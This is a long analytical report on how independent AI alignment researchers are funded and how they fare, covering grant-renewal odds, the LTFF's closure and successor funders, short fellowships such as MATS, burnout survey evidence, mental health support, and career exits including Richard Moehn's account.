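Three years of work requires five renewals on six-month grants and two on one-year grants. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, the chance of unbroken funding is about 33% (0.8⁵) on six-month grants and 64% (0.8²) on one-year grants. The 80% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has published a renewal rate for independent alignment researchers.

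| Chance that each renewal succeeds | Unbroken for three years on six-month grants | Unbroken for three years on one-year grants |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 64% |
| 90% | 59% | 81% |

If each renewal has an 80% chance of success, two out of three researchers on six-month grants would have a gap in income within three years. Researchers would get an average of five grants before their first refusal, which is two and a half years of work on six-month grants and five years on one-year grants. Someone on one-year grants would have a 64% chance of going three years without a gap. To have the same chance on six-month grants, they would need each renewal to succeed about 91% of the time.

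The model leaves a lot out. A refusal from one funder doesn't always cause a gap, because another may step in or savings may cover the delay. A successful renewal can also arrive too late to prevent a gap. And *r* may depend on the length of the grant, because six months may be too short to produce convincing results, and grantmakers may offer six months because they have doubts about someone. Doubling the length of everyone's grants might therefore change *r*.

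Researchers' chances of renewal also differ. If half of them have a 95% chance at each renewal and the other half 65%, the average is still 80%, but about 44% of researchers would get through five renewals, rather than 33%. About 77% of the first half would do so, but only 12% of the second, so an average can look tolerable while one group has little prospect of steady work.

The assumption that grant outcomes are independent fails most badly when a funding shortage affects everyone at once. In an ordinary year, some researchers lose their grants and can apply elsewhere. In 2023, a researcher could lose a renewal because the LTFF was nearly out of money, while other applicants were also looking for alternatives. Good work offers little protection against such a shortage, and a second application is likely to fail for the same reason as the first.

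### Funders of individuals in late 2026

By mid-August 2026, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had announced that they were stepping back and that the fund would close. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had other work they considered more valuable and that many other grantmakers had entered the field since 2017.

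Another reason was the legal difficulty of giving money to individuals. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, wrote that some of the grants he was most excited about, such as grants to individuals, were legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he adjusted which grants he would consider to suit the charity. He thought its caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

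About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka started. Several donors will use the platform to decide together what to fund. They expect to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round and to hold further rounds about every three months. Individuals can apply, but they compete with organisations for the same money. Somebody who just misses a round may have to wait three months for the next, which is half the length of a typical short stipend.

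The other $0.9 million or so will help start the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds created as a successor. It accepts applications from individuals at any time and expects most grants to be below $150,000. The LTFF relied on part-time managers, but the new fund has a full-time team, which hopes to answer quickly and reliably. EA Funds has warned that responses will be slower in the first few months and has promised a report with actual figures before the end of 2026. The fund is starting with about $1 million, which would cover only ten years of one person's work at the LTFF's typical rate, although it is trying to raise more.

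EA Funds expects far more money to reach the field soon, largely from people who have become rich through AI. It thinks the field will then be short of organisations able to use the money, and it especially wants to help people found them. That is promising for researchers who want to build a team. The new fund is also open to researchers who want to keep working alone on the same theory for another year, but what it means for them is less clear, because its announcement emphasises starting projects much more than continuing them.

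### Fellowships of a few months

Short fellowships have become the usual way into alignment research, and they now provide temporary income for far more people than individual grants do. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post announcing a new programme for people in non-research roles, projected 2,000 to 2,500 research places across 20 programmes in 2026. The projection drew on public and private information and was partly extrapolated from data that ended in late 2024. People discussing the field's job market have cited this range, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) repeats it without a separate count.

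Even if the projection is accurate, not all 2,500 places are for full-time alignment research. Some are in AI policy fellowships, and others are in part-time programmes such as AI Safety Camp and SPAR, which matches part-time researchers with mentors. Kairos, which organises SPAR, expected to accept well over 500 people to it in a single round. Some people also hold more than one place. Among 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another fellowship at some point. Even if all 2,500 places were full time, at 12 weeks each they would add up to fewer than 600 person-years of work.

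The better-known full-time programmes last between two and five months:

| Programme | Length | Stipend or further support |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | Possible extension |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals |
| Pivotal, third quarter of 2026 | 9 weeks | Up to 6 months' extension for strong projects |
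| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | For researchers outside the company |

The summer length comes from *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*. The details of the autumn programme come from MATS (2026), which is moving from two cohorts a year to three. The higher winter stipend comes from a later call for applications from MATS (2026). Pivotal (2026) runs its fellowship in London. OpenAI (2026) calls its fellowship, which began on 14 September and ends on 5 February 2027, a pilot.

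Fellows get support that an LTFF grant didn't include, such as a mentor and, at MATS, housing. But they have to start looking for their next income almost as soon as they arrive. In around 2024, MATS's co-director commented that about 63% of all past scholars had applied for funding to work independently straight after the programme. More recently, about three quarters of fellows have continued into an extension of 6 to 12 months, which gives them more time to find their next income.

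Researchers also cannot count on moving from one fellowship to the next. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites its author's unpublished research, which found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review also reports that many programmes accept fewer people than they have room for. If organisers doubt that the remaining applicants are good enough, adding places would not necessarily help those who are turned down.

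### Should funders pay people for longer?

Grantmakers have reasons for keeping grants short. When a critic in an online exchange described the LTFF's managers as sceptical of funding independent researchers, one manager objected that hardly any other funder had supported as many. But the manager also called independent research "a pretty big trap" for certain people. The manager said it could waste their abilities and give them some bad experiences, so the fund had to think carefully before paying for it.

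The critic replied that graduate school can do the same and lasts five to ten times as long. The manager was even more hesitant about recommending graduate school, but didn't think the risk grew in proportion to its length, because many students who are badly suited to a PhD leave early. The critic then suggested telling grantees that they could stop at any time and return the unspent money. The manager thought the fund had done this a few times.

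In theory, that would make longer grants less risky for the funder, but it depends on the researcher recognising that the work is going badly. Altair still couldn't tell after a year of conceptual research. The researcher also has to give up their income, perhaps with no job to go to, which gives them a motive to believe that the next few months will be better.

Funders also have to guard against applicants who are mainly attracted by the money. Habryka worried that some would apply because they expected little supervision and thought they could get away with little visible progress. Donors have doubts too. One reader of the LTFF's grant reports, who mainly supports work on present-day poverty, found it hard to compare paying one person $100,000 for six months of AI safety work with treating more than 50,000 patients in rural Uganda. The reader still appreciated the fund's explanations, which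 would be harder to give for a three-year grant with no fixed plan.

One argument for longer grants is that people take a long time to become useful in alignment. One independent researcher with a year or two of funding argued that the first grant was easy to get, but that nobody had a plan for supporting people in the long term outside the AI labs. Project grants suit people who can leave their career for a year, do the work and go back. Alignment researchers may need at least a year of study first, and by the end of the project their old career may no longer be open to them. The researcher could imagine applying successfully every year for ten years, but thought it would be very stressful and might not be possible.

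Others think short, closely specified grants are particularly bad for finding new approaches. They propose paying promising young researchers for one to three years with little evaluation along the way. One supporter objected to a fellowship that asked applicants for a technical specification of their research, since nobody can specify an idea they haven't had. If alignment is as preparadigmatic as Wentworth believed, this is a serious objection to funding by project.

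The LTFF sometimes came close to funding a person rather than a project. It gave Turner a series of grants from 2020 onwards, although Habryka disagreed quite strongly with Turner's choice of research directions. Habryka valued the quality of the work, and thought results that proved him partly wrong about a direction especially deserved rewarding. He considered the grants among the best the fund had made in recent years. The fund also paid half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years so that she could pursue her mathematical agenda, and MIRI paid the other half. Turner and Kosoy already had track records that a grantmaker could judge, unlike a newcomer asking for three years of freedom.

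A grantmaker on Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, wasn't sure that even a much larger budget would justify stipends of one to three years for newcomers without good mentors, useful feedback, other support and, where necessary, access to the most capable AI models. The grantmaker suggested a PhD instead, which can offer three to five years of funding, a supervisor with an interest in the student's success and a good deal of freedom.

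Supporters of exploratory research doubted that PhD students would be free to pursue it, because supervisors and the wider field expect publications. One participant guessed that only one or two of about a dozen professors they knew of would gladly support a student doing this kind of work. Another thought a PhD could still make sense for the student, because it is one of the few sources of stable income, but found it a strange thing to fund if the aim was to find new approaches to alignment.

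Hobbhahn called independent research a "band-aid" and preferred creating more organisations. He suggested giving groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for about a year, to cover salaries, computing and office costs. The groups could extend other people's agendas at first and develop their own later. Members would have colleagues as well as money, but they would still need another grant after a year, and the plan would not help someone whose agenda interests nobody else.

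The objection about mentorship is strongest for people who are still learning and weaker for established researchers with their own agendas, who mostly need time and a few good critics. A funder could reasonably offer newcomers short grants with a mentor and established researchers grants of two or three years. There is little public evidence to test such a policy. In 2023 the LTFF had no published data on how people it had paid to learn were doing several years later, and it was still preparing an evaluation.

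Training programmes may be able to combine a longer commitment with supervision. Ryan Kidd, writing for MATS, said it hoped to launch a one- to two-year residency. But mentors are already scarce, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organisations prefer to hire people who can work with little supervision. A mentor who spends two years with one resident has less time for the next group of newcomers.

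## Burnout and how common it is

A researcher who works for months without feedback and then has to look for another grant may well become exhausted. It is harder to establish how often this turns into burnout, partly because people use the word to mean several different things.

### What counts as burnout

Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness caused by work. It isn't a clinical diagnosis, and it is more than the tiredness people feel before a deadline, which usually goes away after a few days off.

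Several other problems resemble burnout. Depression is a clinical disorder that affects the rest of a person's life as well as their work. Someone with severe anxiety may worry constantly and still get a lot done. A lonely researcher wants more or closer company, but may have plenty of energy for research. People also lose interest in projects for good reasons, such as realising that an idea won't work.

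Loneliness and depressive symptoms often occur together. *Associations of loneliness with mental health and with social and physical activity* surveyed 7,203 students at German universities in autumn 2021 and found that those with depressive symptoms had about eight times the odds of reporting loneliness as those without.

Burnout doesn't always affect the same people as depression and anxiety. Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues (2022), in *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction*, surveyed 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area and scored burnout, depression, anxiety and loneliness separately. Women tended to have higher burnout scores, while men tended to have higher depression and anxiety scores. Researchers with strong social networks scored lower on depression and anxiety, but network strength did not help predict burnout. These differences suggest that burnout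 is distinct from depression.

### The Greenberg survey

The figures that people in AI safety cite come from Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking. He described them to host Luisa Rodriguez in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off after work | 68% |
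| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| At least moderate harm to their effectiveness | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |

Greenberg gave most of these numbers, and the last two come from a forum post about the episode. Clearer Thinking does not appear to have published the results or the exact questions, so all the figures are second-hand.

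The survey was small and not specifically about AI safety. Greenberg put the number of respondents at 60 to 110, depending on the question, and Rodriguez (2026) gives about 80 in her summary of the episode. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Clearer Thinking posted what seems to be the invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum. It was open to anyone who worked or had worked on a high-impact problem, and its examples included climate change, animal welfare, global health and AI safety. The survey was anonymous and took 5 to 15 minutes.

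Neither Greenberg nor Rodriguez gave separate results for independent researchers, or even for AI safety. The survey therefore cannot show that independents fare worse than employees. The forum post contains an unchecked assumption that people in AI safety were about as badly off as the other respondents, or possibly worse.

The 59% also covers much more than burnout in the strict sense. Greenberg said that these respondents had "some experience with burnout", and that the word could mean a loss of motivation or feeling too stressed to function. Someone who was exhausted for a month three years ago, or who had become bored with a project, might have ticked the box. Respondents chose from a list of problems, and the median respondent chose six.

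The figures could be far off if people who had burnt out were more or less likely to respond than everyone else. They may be more willing to answer a survey about psychological difficulties. If they were twice as likely to respond, a true rate of 42% would produce 59% among respondents. But exhausted people may also ignore surveys, and people who have left the field may never see the invitation. If people who had burnt out were half as likely to respond, the true rate would be about 74%. Even without bias, a sample of this size has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 12 percentage points.

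Greenberg also reported that very few respondents appeared to have major depressive disorder or generalised anxiety disorder. Rodriguez found this surprising, given how many had thought about leaving. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a great deal without having either disorder, as one would expect if much of the problem is burnout or chronic stress.

Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez that burnout becomes more common the longer their clients do this work. Many clients start out excited but later alternate between working as hard as they can and crashing. One respondent described swinging between frantic work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". The therapists only see people who have asked for help, but if they are right about the timing, a survey of people with less than ten years in the field may miss some of the worst cases.

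Loneliness may be more common among people who live far from the main centres of AI safety. In a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in the field or hoped to, 14 of the 36 who answered (39%) said they often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing this career. More than half of the 37 did not yet have a role in AI safety, and the survey had no question about burnout.

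### Catastrophic risk or ordinary insecurity

The forum post about Greenberg's figures led to an argument over their cause. One commenter doubted that AI safety was unusually harmful. People like to think they are suffering from the burden of preventing a catastrophe, the commenter wrote, but that explanation is flattering. AI safety may simply have become a familiar kind of workplace, with long hours, competition for status, perfectionism and uncertain careers.

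The commenter had used a chatbot to find figures for early-career academics, and many looked similar to Greenberg's. At least three of the chatbot's figures are accurate. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies covering 23,469 PhD students and estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. From nine studies, it estimated that 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. Naumann and colleagues found that 24% of their Berlin sample were severely or very severely lonely, but they collected their data during a strict COVID-19 lockdown, which probably raised the figure.

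But the two sets of numbers measure different things. In Greenberg's survey, 29% of respondents picked "hopelessness or depression" from a list. The PhD students counted as depressed if they scored above a threshold on a questionnaire, a method that Satinsky and colleagues say identifies about twice as many people as a clinical interview. The closest equivalent in Greenberg's survey is the number of respondents with a likely depressive disorder, which he described only as very few. By that measure, his respondents may have been in better mental health than the PhD students, which would be evidence against the idea that working on catastrophic risk is exceptionally damaging.

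A second commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They argued that academics have poor mental health because of bad pay, too many PhDs for the available posts and no job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if people in it are just as distressed, something else must be harming them. The commenter suggested constant exposure to potential catastrophe, with effects similar to the compassion fatigue and second-hand trauma that people in caring professions can develop.

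The first commenter replied that AI safety does have an insecure workforce. Many people move between fellowships and grants that last a few months, whereas postdocs usually have funding for a year or more. The first commenter has the stronger case here, because a field can have plenty of money while many of the people in it don't know how they will pay the rent in six months.

Other participants suggested that the subject itself could matter. One had found AI safety much more upsetting than work on poverty or animal welfare, though they wondered whether they had just been better at putting those subjects out of their mind. Another pointed out that stress and motivation may have the same source. People change careers and work hard because they believe a disaster is coming and that they can help prevent it, and the same belief keeps them awake at night. If so, it will be difficult to reduce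 the stress without reducing the motivation.

Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety, also blames the subject. In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, he says he believes that their problems follow patterns highly specific to this group. One of his examples is a scientist at an AI lab who checks AI safety influencers constantly and has made the field part of his identity. Ivanov changed the details of his cases to protect his clients, so the lab job may not be real, and readers can't rely on it as evidence against the theory that insecure work is to blame.

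Comparisons with other fields that work on large, discouraging problems are of limited help. In Life in Conservation, a survey of 2,281 conservationists in 125 countries, 41.3% reported high or very high psychological distress. But conservationists may also have insecure jobs, so their distress may not come only from the subject of their work.

Separating the two explanations would require comparing people who differ in one respect but not the other. Suppose researchers gave the same burnout questionnaire to four groups and got the following results, which are invented:

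| | Short grant or contract | Permanent post |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 60% | 40% |
| Another research field | 55% | 35% |

In this example, insecure work adds 20 percentage points in both fields and working in AI safety adds only 5, so most of the difference would come from ordinary job insecurity. The subject would matter more if burnout affected 60% of people with insecure work in AI safety and 55% of those with secure work, compared with 40% and 35% in the other field. Insecurity and the subject could also reinforce each other, in which case burnout would be especially common among people in AI safety with short grants, a group that includes most independent researchers.

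Even this comparison would have a weakness, because anxious people may be more likely to go into AI safety. Following the same people for several years would be better. If somebody's burnout eased after they moved from a grant to a permanent post and continued the same research, job insecurity would be the more likely cause. Researchers could also ask participants how likely they think a catastrophe is, and check whether those who become more pessimistic go on to become more exhausted. They would need to keep surveying people who leave the field, since otherwise the most exhausted would disappear from the data.

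### Telling people early that they aren't good enough

Academics and alignment researchers both go through repeated selection, and people in alignment had argued about its effects well before Greenberg's survey. In late 2022, a student who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment posted *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* in response to a proposal about who should stay in the field. Under the proposal, only people whose ability exceeded some threshold should stay in alignment research, and others should help in other ways.

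The student objected that nobody can judge this reliably after someone has spent only a year on alignment, because people improve. The student thought that the community treats research ability as fixed and easy to assess, and that constant hints that people aren't good enough and never will be were probably a major cause of burnout. But the student did not know whether burnout was more common in the community than elsewhere, and nobody had measured it.

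In one reply, a commenter said that a senior member of the community had told them at a workshop in 2015 that they were probably not smart enough for alignment. The commenter had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months, and found the remark "incredibly disheartening". Other senior people encouraged them to continue. Two years later, the person who had discouraged them admitted to having been wrong, though the commenter added that they hadn't yet done much impressive alignment research.

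A former AI safety researcher had the opposite experience. They had fallen below the threshold and wished they had given up earlier. They thought blunter advice might have helped, although they weren't sure they would have believed it. They were happier in a relaxed, well-paid machine learning job, and feared that pushing too many people into AI safety would make more people suffer as they had.

Some readers defended selection. One argued that medicine rejects people at several stages because bad doctors do harm, and that bad alignment research can do harm too, but most of it takes place outside institutions that could filter people. Another thought the case for selection depended on how much the best researchers contribute. If they are a thousand times as valuable as good ones, searching for them makes sense, but if they are only three times as valuable, training matters more. Others replied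 that people in alignment are far more open than people in other demanding fields about telling newcomers they may not be smart enough, and that many capable people rule themselves out as a result.

Another participant described how selection and fear of catastrophe can combine. If the world may end, any day off seems like a betrayal. But someone who also believes they aren't good enough to help gets no relief from working, because no amount of effort will be enough. A related suggestion was to distinguish people who are excited by alignment from those who do it mainly out of obligation, since enthusiasts may enjoy the work and improve even if they start out weak.

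Early ranking could increase burnout in some people and prevent it in others. Naumann and colleagues found that doctoral researchers with more confidence in their ability to cope had lower burnout scores, which fits the student's argument, but burnout may also reduce confidence. Testing the effect of early ranking would require following newcomers of similar ability who received different advice. Independent researchers would be especially useful to study because funders judge their ability again each time they apply for another grant.

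### How isolation and insecure income could lead to exhaustion

Nobody appears to have followed independent alignment researchers over time to see whether isolation or a lost grant leads to burnout. Evidence for some of the steps from one to the other comes mostly from PhD students, who also work on long, uncertain projects on modest incomes.

Lack of rest is the best-supported step. Bussmann mentioned guilt about days off. Doctoral researchers in Berlin who were happier with their holidays and work-life balance had lower burnout scores. Among Greenberg's respondents, difficulty switching off was the most common problem. One wrote that "'I did enough today' almost never arrives", because the world's needs have no limit.

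Poor supervision may also contribute. The Berlin researchers who were more satisfied with their supervision had lower burnout scores. Those doing an individual doctorate had higher scores than those in a structured programme, which typically provides courses and a group of fellow students. An independent researcher usually has less structure than either. But Naumann and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether poor supervision exhausts people or exhausted people become more critical of their supervisors.

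The evidence that loneliness itself causes burnout is weaker, given the Berlin result on social networks, though one survey during a lockdown isn't conclusive. If the result holds more generally, sharing an office may make a researcher less lonely without protecting them from burnout, while a good mentor may do more to prevent it.

The evidence on insecure income is similar. In several of the studies that Satinsky and colleagues reviewed, money worries and uncertain career prospects were associated with poor mental health. *Psychological Outcomes and Research Engagement Among PhD Students*, a review of research on students in medicine and health, includes a study in which employment pressure was associated with anxiety and depression. None of these findings concerns burnout. In Berlin, people who were more satisfied with their career prospects had less depression and anxiety, but career satisfaction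 did not help predict burnout.

Insecure income could still lead to burnout indirectly. A researcher with a grant renewal due in two months may skip a holiday to finish a paper, or do paid work in the evenings. Exhaustion would then slow the research and weaken the next application, giving them another reason not to rest. Each step is plausible, but nobody has shown that exhausted researchers lose more grants. About half of Greenberg's respondents said that their psychological difficulties harmed their effectiveness, but he hasn't reported how much of that harm came from burnout.

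### Therapy groups and coaching

Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit, runs groups in which trained peers, who need not be therapists, guide participants through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its operations lead wrote in 2026 that participants in earlier groups, who came from effective altruism generally, seemed to gain 4 to 8 productive hours a week. The groups were free, and the next round, tentatively planned for November, would give priority to people in AI safety.

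A gain of 4 to 8 hours would be very large, at 10 to 20% of a 40-hour week. But the estimate comes from the organisation that runs the groups, and the operations lead did not mention a comparison group. People tend to join such programmes when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved anyway. Productivity is also an imperfect measure of burnout, because a participant could gain eight hours by resting less. A fairer test would assign applicants at random to join immediately or wait a few months, and measure exhaustion as well as hours.

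General-purpose therapy may not suit people who fear a catastrophe from AI. Ivanov gave the example of a woman whose therapist treated this fear as irrational, which made her more anxious and left her feeling misunderstood. Greenberg warned about a CBT exercise in which people weigh the evidence for and against a worry. It can help someone who fears that a friend dislikes them, but people in AI safety have often already studied the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. He recommended asking how much fear would be useful, resting properly and limiting time spent on news. Some of his respondents said that starting concrete work had made them less anxious. Greenberg was promoting a self-help book at the time, and he reported no tests of this advice on people with burnout.

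There may already be enough therapists and coaches. In nearly five years, one coach had received only about a dozen enquiries from the effective altruism community outside conferences. The coach pointed to a directory of about 80 providers and a group of 122 coaches and therapists, and was puzzled that so few people contacted them. The person who wrote the post about Greenberg's survey had looked for a therapist and found the existing directories not very helpful. Both could be right, since a long list of names doesn't show which therapists understand people's work. Reluctance to ask for help is common elsewhere too. Satinsky and colleagues report that only about a quarter of PhD students with mental health problems were receiving treatment, and that the obstacles included lack of time or money and fear of harming their careers.

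More support need not be expensive. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* guesses that about $300,000 would pay for a set of missing services, including regular therapy that people could get before a crisis. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of advice last updated in April 2023, is free, but no one has published a measure of whether it helps its readers.

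Some proposals would work better for employees than for independents. The post about Greenberg's survey recommended that organisations pay for mental health care and train managers to support their staff, but independent researchers have neither an employer nor a manager. The post also suggested asking funders to include money for mental health support in grants. Independents could join informal support groups, though a LessWrong commenter warned against relying on the same people for research, career advice and emotional support, because a group with that much influence over its members can become cult-like. A therapist outside the field avoids this problem, but the researcher has to find the money and may have to spend the first few sessions explaining alignment.

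## Where independent researchers go when they stop

An exit is when someone stops working as an independent alignment researcher, whatever they do next. Some join a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Others go to a nonprofit, a government institute or a university, start an organisation, take a job outside AI safety, or find no job. An exit alone does not mean that someone burned out, because people also leave when they run out of money, get a better offer or change their minds.

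### Richard Moehn's four years

Richard Moehn, a software developer in Kagoshima, Japan, spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher, then described his exit in unusual detail in *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020). He wrote that people had treated him well and urged others to stay in the field.

Moehn had a bachelor's degree in computer science. In April 2016 he became a research student at Kagoshima University, where he experimented with interrupting AI systems that learn from rewards. He also spent a lot of time looking for a job or internship at an alignment organisation. From 2017 he supported himself with part-time work and wrote software that he hoped would impress particular employers. One of them, Ought, turned him down in 2018, but he improved one of its programs anyway.

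Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, then funded Moehn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Moehn had budgeted $5,000 a month, which would be $45,000 over nine months. He noted that this sounds like a lot to a student but not to a software developer. The money also had to cover his social insurance, the time he spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without income. When the funding ended, he applied to the LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund, and both rejected him. He knew of no other promising funder and no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely.

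He explained what had gone wrong as a cycle of requirements. Funding gives a researcher time to study and do research, and study provides the knowledge needed to get results. Someone who lives far from other researchers also needs money and time to travel and build relationships with them. Good results and good relationships then lead to more funding. A weakness anywhere in the cycle eventually reduces funding, which makes the weakness harder to fix.

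Moehn thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about writing good software and working professionally, but less about mathematics, machine learning and how to do research, which seemed to matter more. He spent months of Christiano's funding on studying, including the basics of machine learning for the third time, and still didn't know enough. He also wasted time, and had only just got this under control when the money ran out. His results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to keep funding him.

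His other weakness was that he rarely met alignment researchers, because for family reasons he didn't want to move to one of the research centres. He missed the best summer schools and conferences, and felt he couldn't spare the time and money for the next best. As a result, he wasn't close enough to people who could have persuaded the funds' managers of his potential.

AI Safety Camp accepted Moehn for its 2020 programme in Toronto and chose his research proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May. He therefore missed the chance to work with collaborators on his own project, and perhaps to produce results he could show in his next application.

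Moehn's view of his mistakes changed after he left. Two weeks after publishing the essay, he added that his biggest mistake had probably been to aim for results and a job from the beginning instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning machine learning. By December 2020 he thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, so that each built on the last. In May 2021 he added that this would also have helped him build relationships with researchers in that area. His career fits both explanations, but the first is a reason to study for longer before applying for grants, and the second is a reason to specialise early.

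He could have returned to part-time work, filled the gaps in his knowledge and tried again, but he didn't feel like it. After four years of doing what he thought he should, he wanted to try what was fun, which was developing software and perhaps managing people. He found software satisfying because he could tell when it worked, whereas he always doubted whether his research was useful. Later in 2020, after giving up research, he began coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp.

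### Changed beliefs and a move in the other direction

A grant might have kept Moehn in alignment for longer, since he still thought the work was worth doing. It probably wouldn't have kept another person, who explained on the Effective Altruism Forum why they had left AI safety after years of working on it. This person believed that people can permanently stop suffering within their lifetime, using methods developed over thousands of years, and claimed to know this from experience.

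The author argued that AI safety should come first only under certain conditions. Working on safety for ten years and dealing with suffering afterwards makes sense if very powerful AI will arrive in ten years and kill everyone unless people do one particular thing, which they can do in time. But if people can't prevent the catastrophe, or it was never going to happen, the work achieves nothing, and the person could have spent those years free of suffering. The author thought the choice depended mainly on how likely someone's efforts were to affect the outcome, and concluded that ending one's own suffering and then helping others do the same might well prevent more suffering overall.

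Someone can accept the claim about suffering and still reject this conclusion, because even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe could be worth a great deal if billions of people would otherwise die. The author also acknowledged that people can pursue both aims at once, as they had done for years. The argument therefore explains a change of priorities better than a decision to stop safety work altogether. The author didn't say whether they had worked independently or for an employer.

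People also leave organisations to do independent research. Duleba, who studies Wentworth's agenda full time, left MIRI amicably near the beginning of 2026. She had run its communications team for about a year and a half, then helped Yudkowsky write, edit and launch a book. After the launch she had too little to do, and she felt better suited to mathematical problems. When she described the move, she was waiting to hear whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund would support her. Her move added one person to technical alignment research, although it reduced the number of people employed in AI safety.

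### What happened to MATS fellows

Nobody appears to have followed a complete group of independent researchers after their grants ended. The closest comparison is a group of 36 people who took part in a MATS extension from April to July 2024. They had generally secured their own funding from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, and about 45% of them worked remotely, so the circumstances of many were similar to those of independent researchers. They had more support, though, including research managers who helped them plan their projects.

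The forum discussion of Greenberg's survey in 2026 included figures on this group as evidence that careers in AI safety are insecure. It gave the number of people as 18, which is how many answered when MATS contacted the group about five months after the extension. The percentages MATS published correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Situation in December 2024 | People | Share of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
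| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD | 4 | 22% |
| Established organisation | 3 | 17% |
| No employment | 3 | 17% |
| Co-founded an organisation | 1 | 6% |
| Learning skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 | 6% |

MATS's summary puts 6% at technical safety organisations, but its more detailed discussion puts about 17% at established organisations of all kinds. The categories add up to 18 people with the 17% figure.

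The unemployment rate is very uncertain because half the group didn't answer. It was 8% (3 of 36) if everyone who didn't answer had a job, and 58% (21 of 36) if none of them did. The true figure was probably well between these extremes, but three people are too few to support any claim about the usual rate.

MATS regarded the three cases as a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. It said people got stuck when they had no good alternative to their first choice of job, struggled to move from supervised research into industry, or lacked technical skills or research experience. Visas were also an obstacle for people who wanted to work in the United States. These problems resemble Moehn's, although he had no programme to help him and these fellows had recently left a selective one.

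Few people in the group got the job they wanted. Most hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join a lab, but in a technical role unrelated to safety. Two people started or continued a PhD, which had been their first choice.

A second figure in the discussion is that 63% of past MATS scholars had sought funding to work independently. This includes people whom funders refused, so it is the share who wanted to continue, not the share who became independent researchers. In another discussion, a commenter quoted a statement that fewer than half of the scholars in one MATS round had received funding for independent research. The commenter didn't think this was necessarily bad, since such work is very hard for people with little experience.

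### Staying in the field without a stable job

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety. It applied this figure only to alumni who had graduated before 2025 in the call for applications to its ninth programme. It dropped that cutoff in the call for its summer 2026 programme and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security.

The change matters because most fellows in recent cohorts go straight into an extension. If MATS counts people in extensions as working in AI safety, a large recent cohort can raise the retention rate before any of its members has found a job. Counting only earlier graduates largely avoids this problem.

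Even among earlier graduates, the share still doing alignment work is a poor measure of job security, because a researcher whose grant ends next month counts as retained, just like one with a three-year contract. In the 2024 survey of 72 alumni, MATS found that 78% were still doing alignment work, close to the later figure of 80%. But more than a third of those who had stayed were independent researchers. The rest said they were "working/interning", a category that includes internships as well as permanent jobs.

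Of the 18 people from the 2024 extension, about 83% were doing at least some safety work five months later. But only eight (44%) were in a PhD, at an established organisation or at one they had co-founded, and even some of those positions may have been insecure.

*Where do AI Safety fellows go?* covers more programmes, including several in AI governance and one in journalism. It uses the profiles of 647 alumni, 72 of whom (11.1%) had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 20.2% for ERA, which seems to lead many people into other fellowships, but only 6.9% for MATS. Some people may repeat fellowships to learn from a new mentor, while others may mainly need the stipend. A reader asked how many in the second group would be better served by a grant, but the profiles don't show this.

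The author also made a preliminary estimate that 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits, but warned that it was quick and relied on AI tools and subjective judgement. The estimate appears to support MATS's figure independently, although the data include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. Assuming the data cover half of all alumni and 80% of those people have stayed in the field, the overall rate would be 65% if half of the missing people have also stayed, and 50% if only a fifth have.

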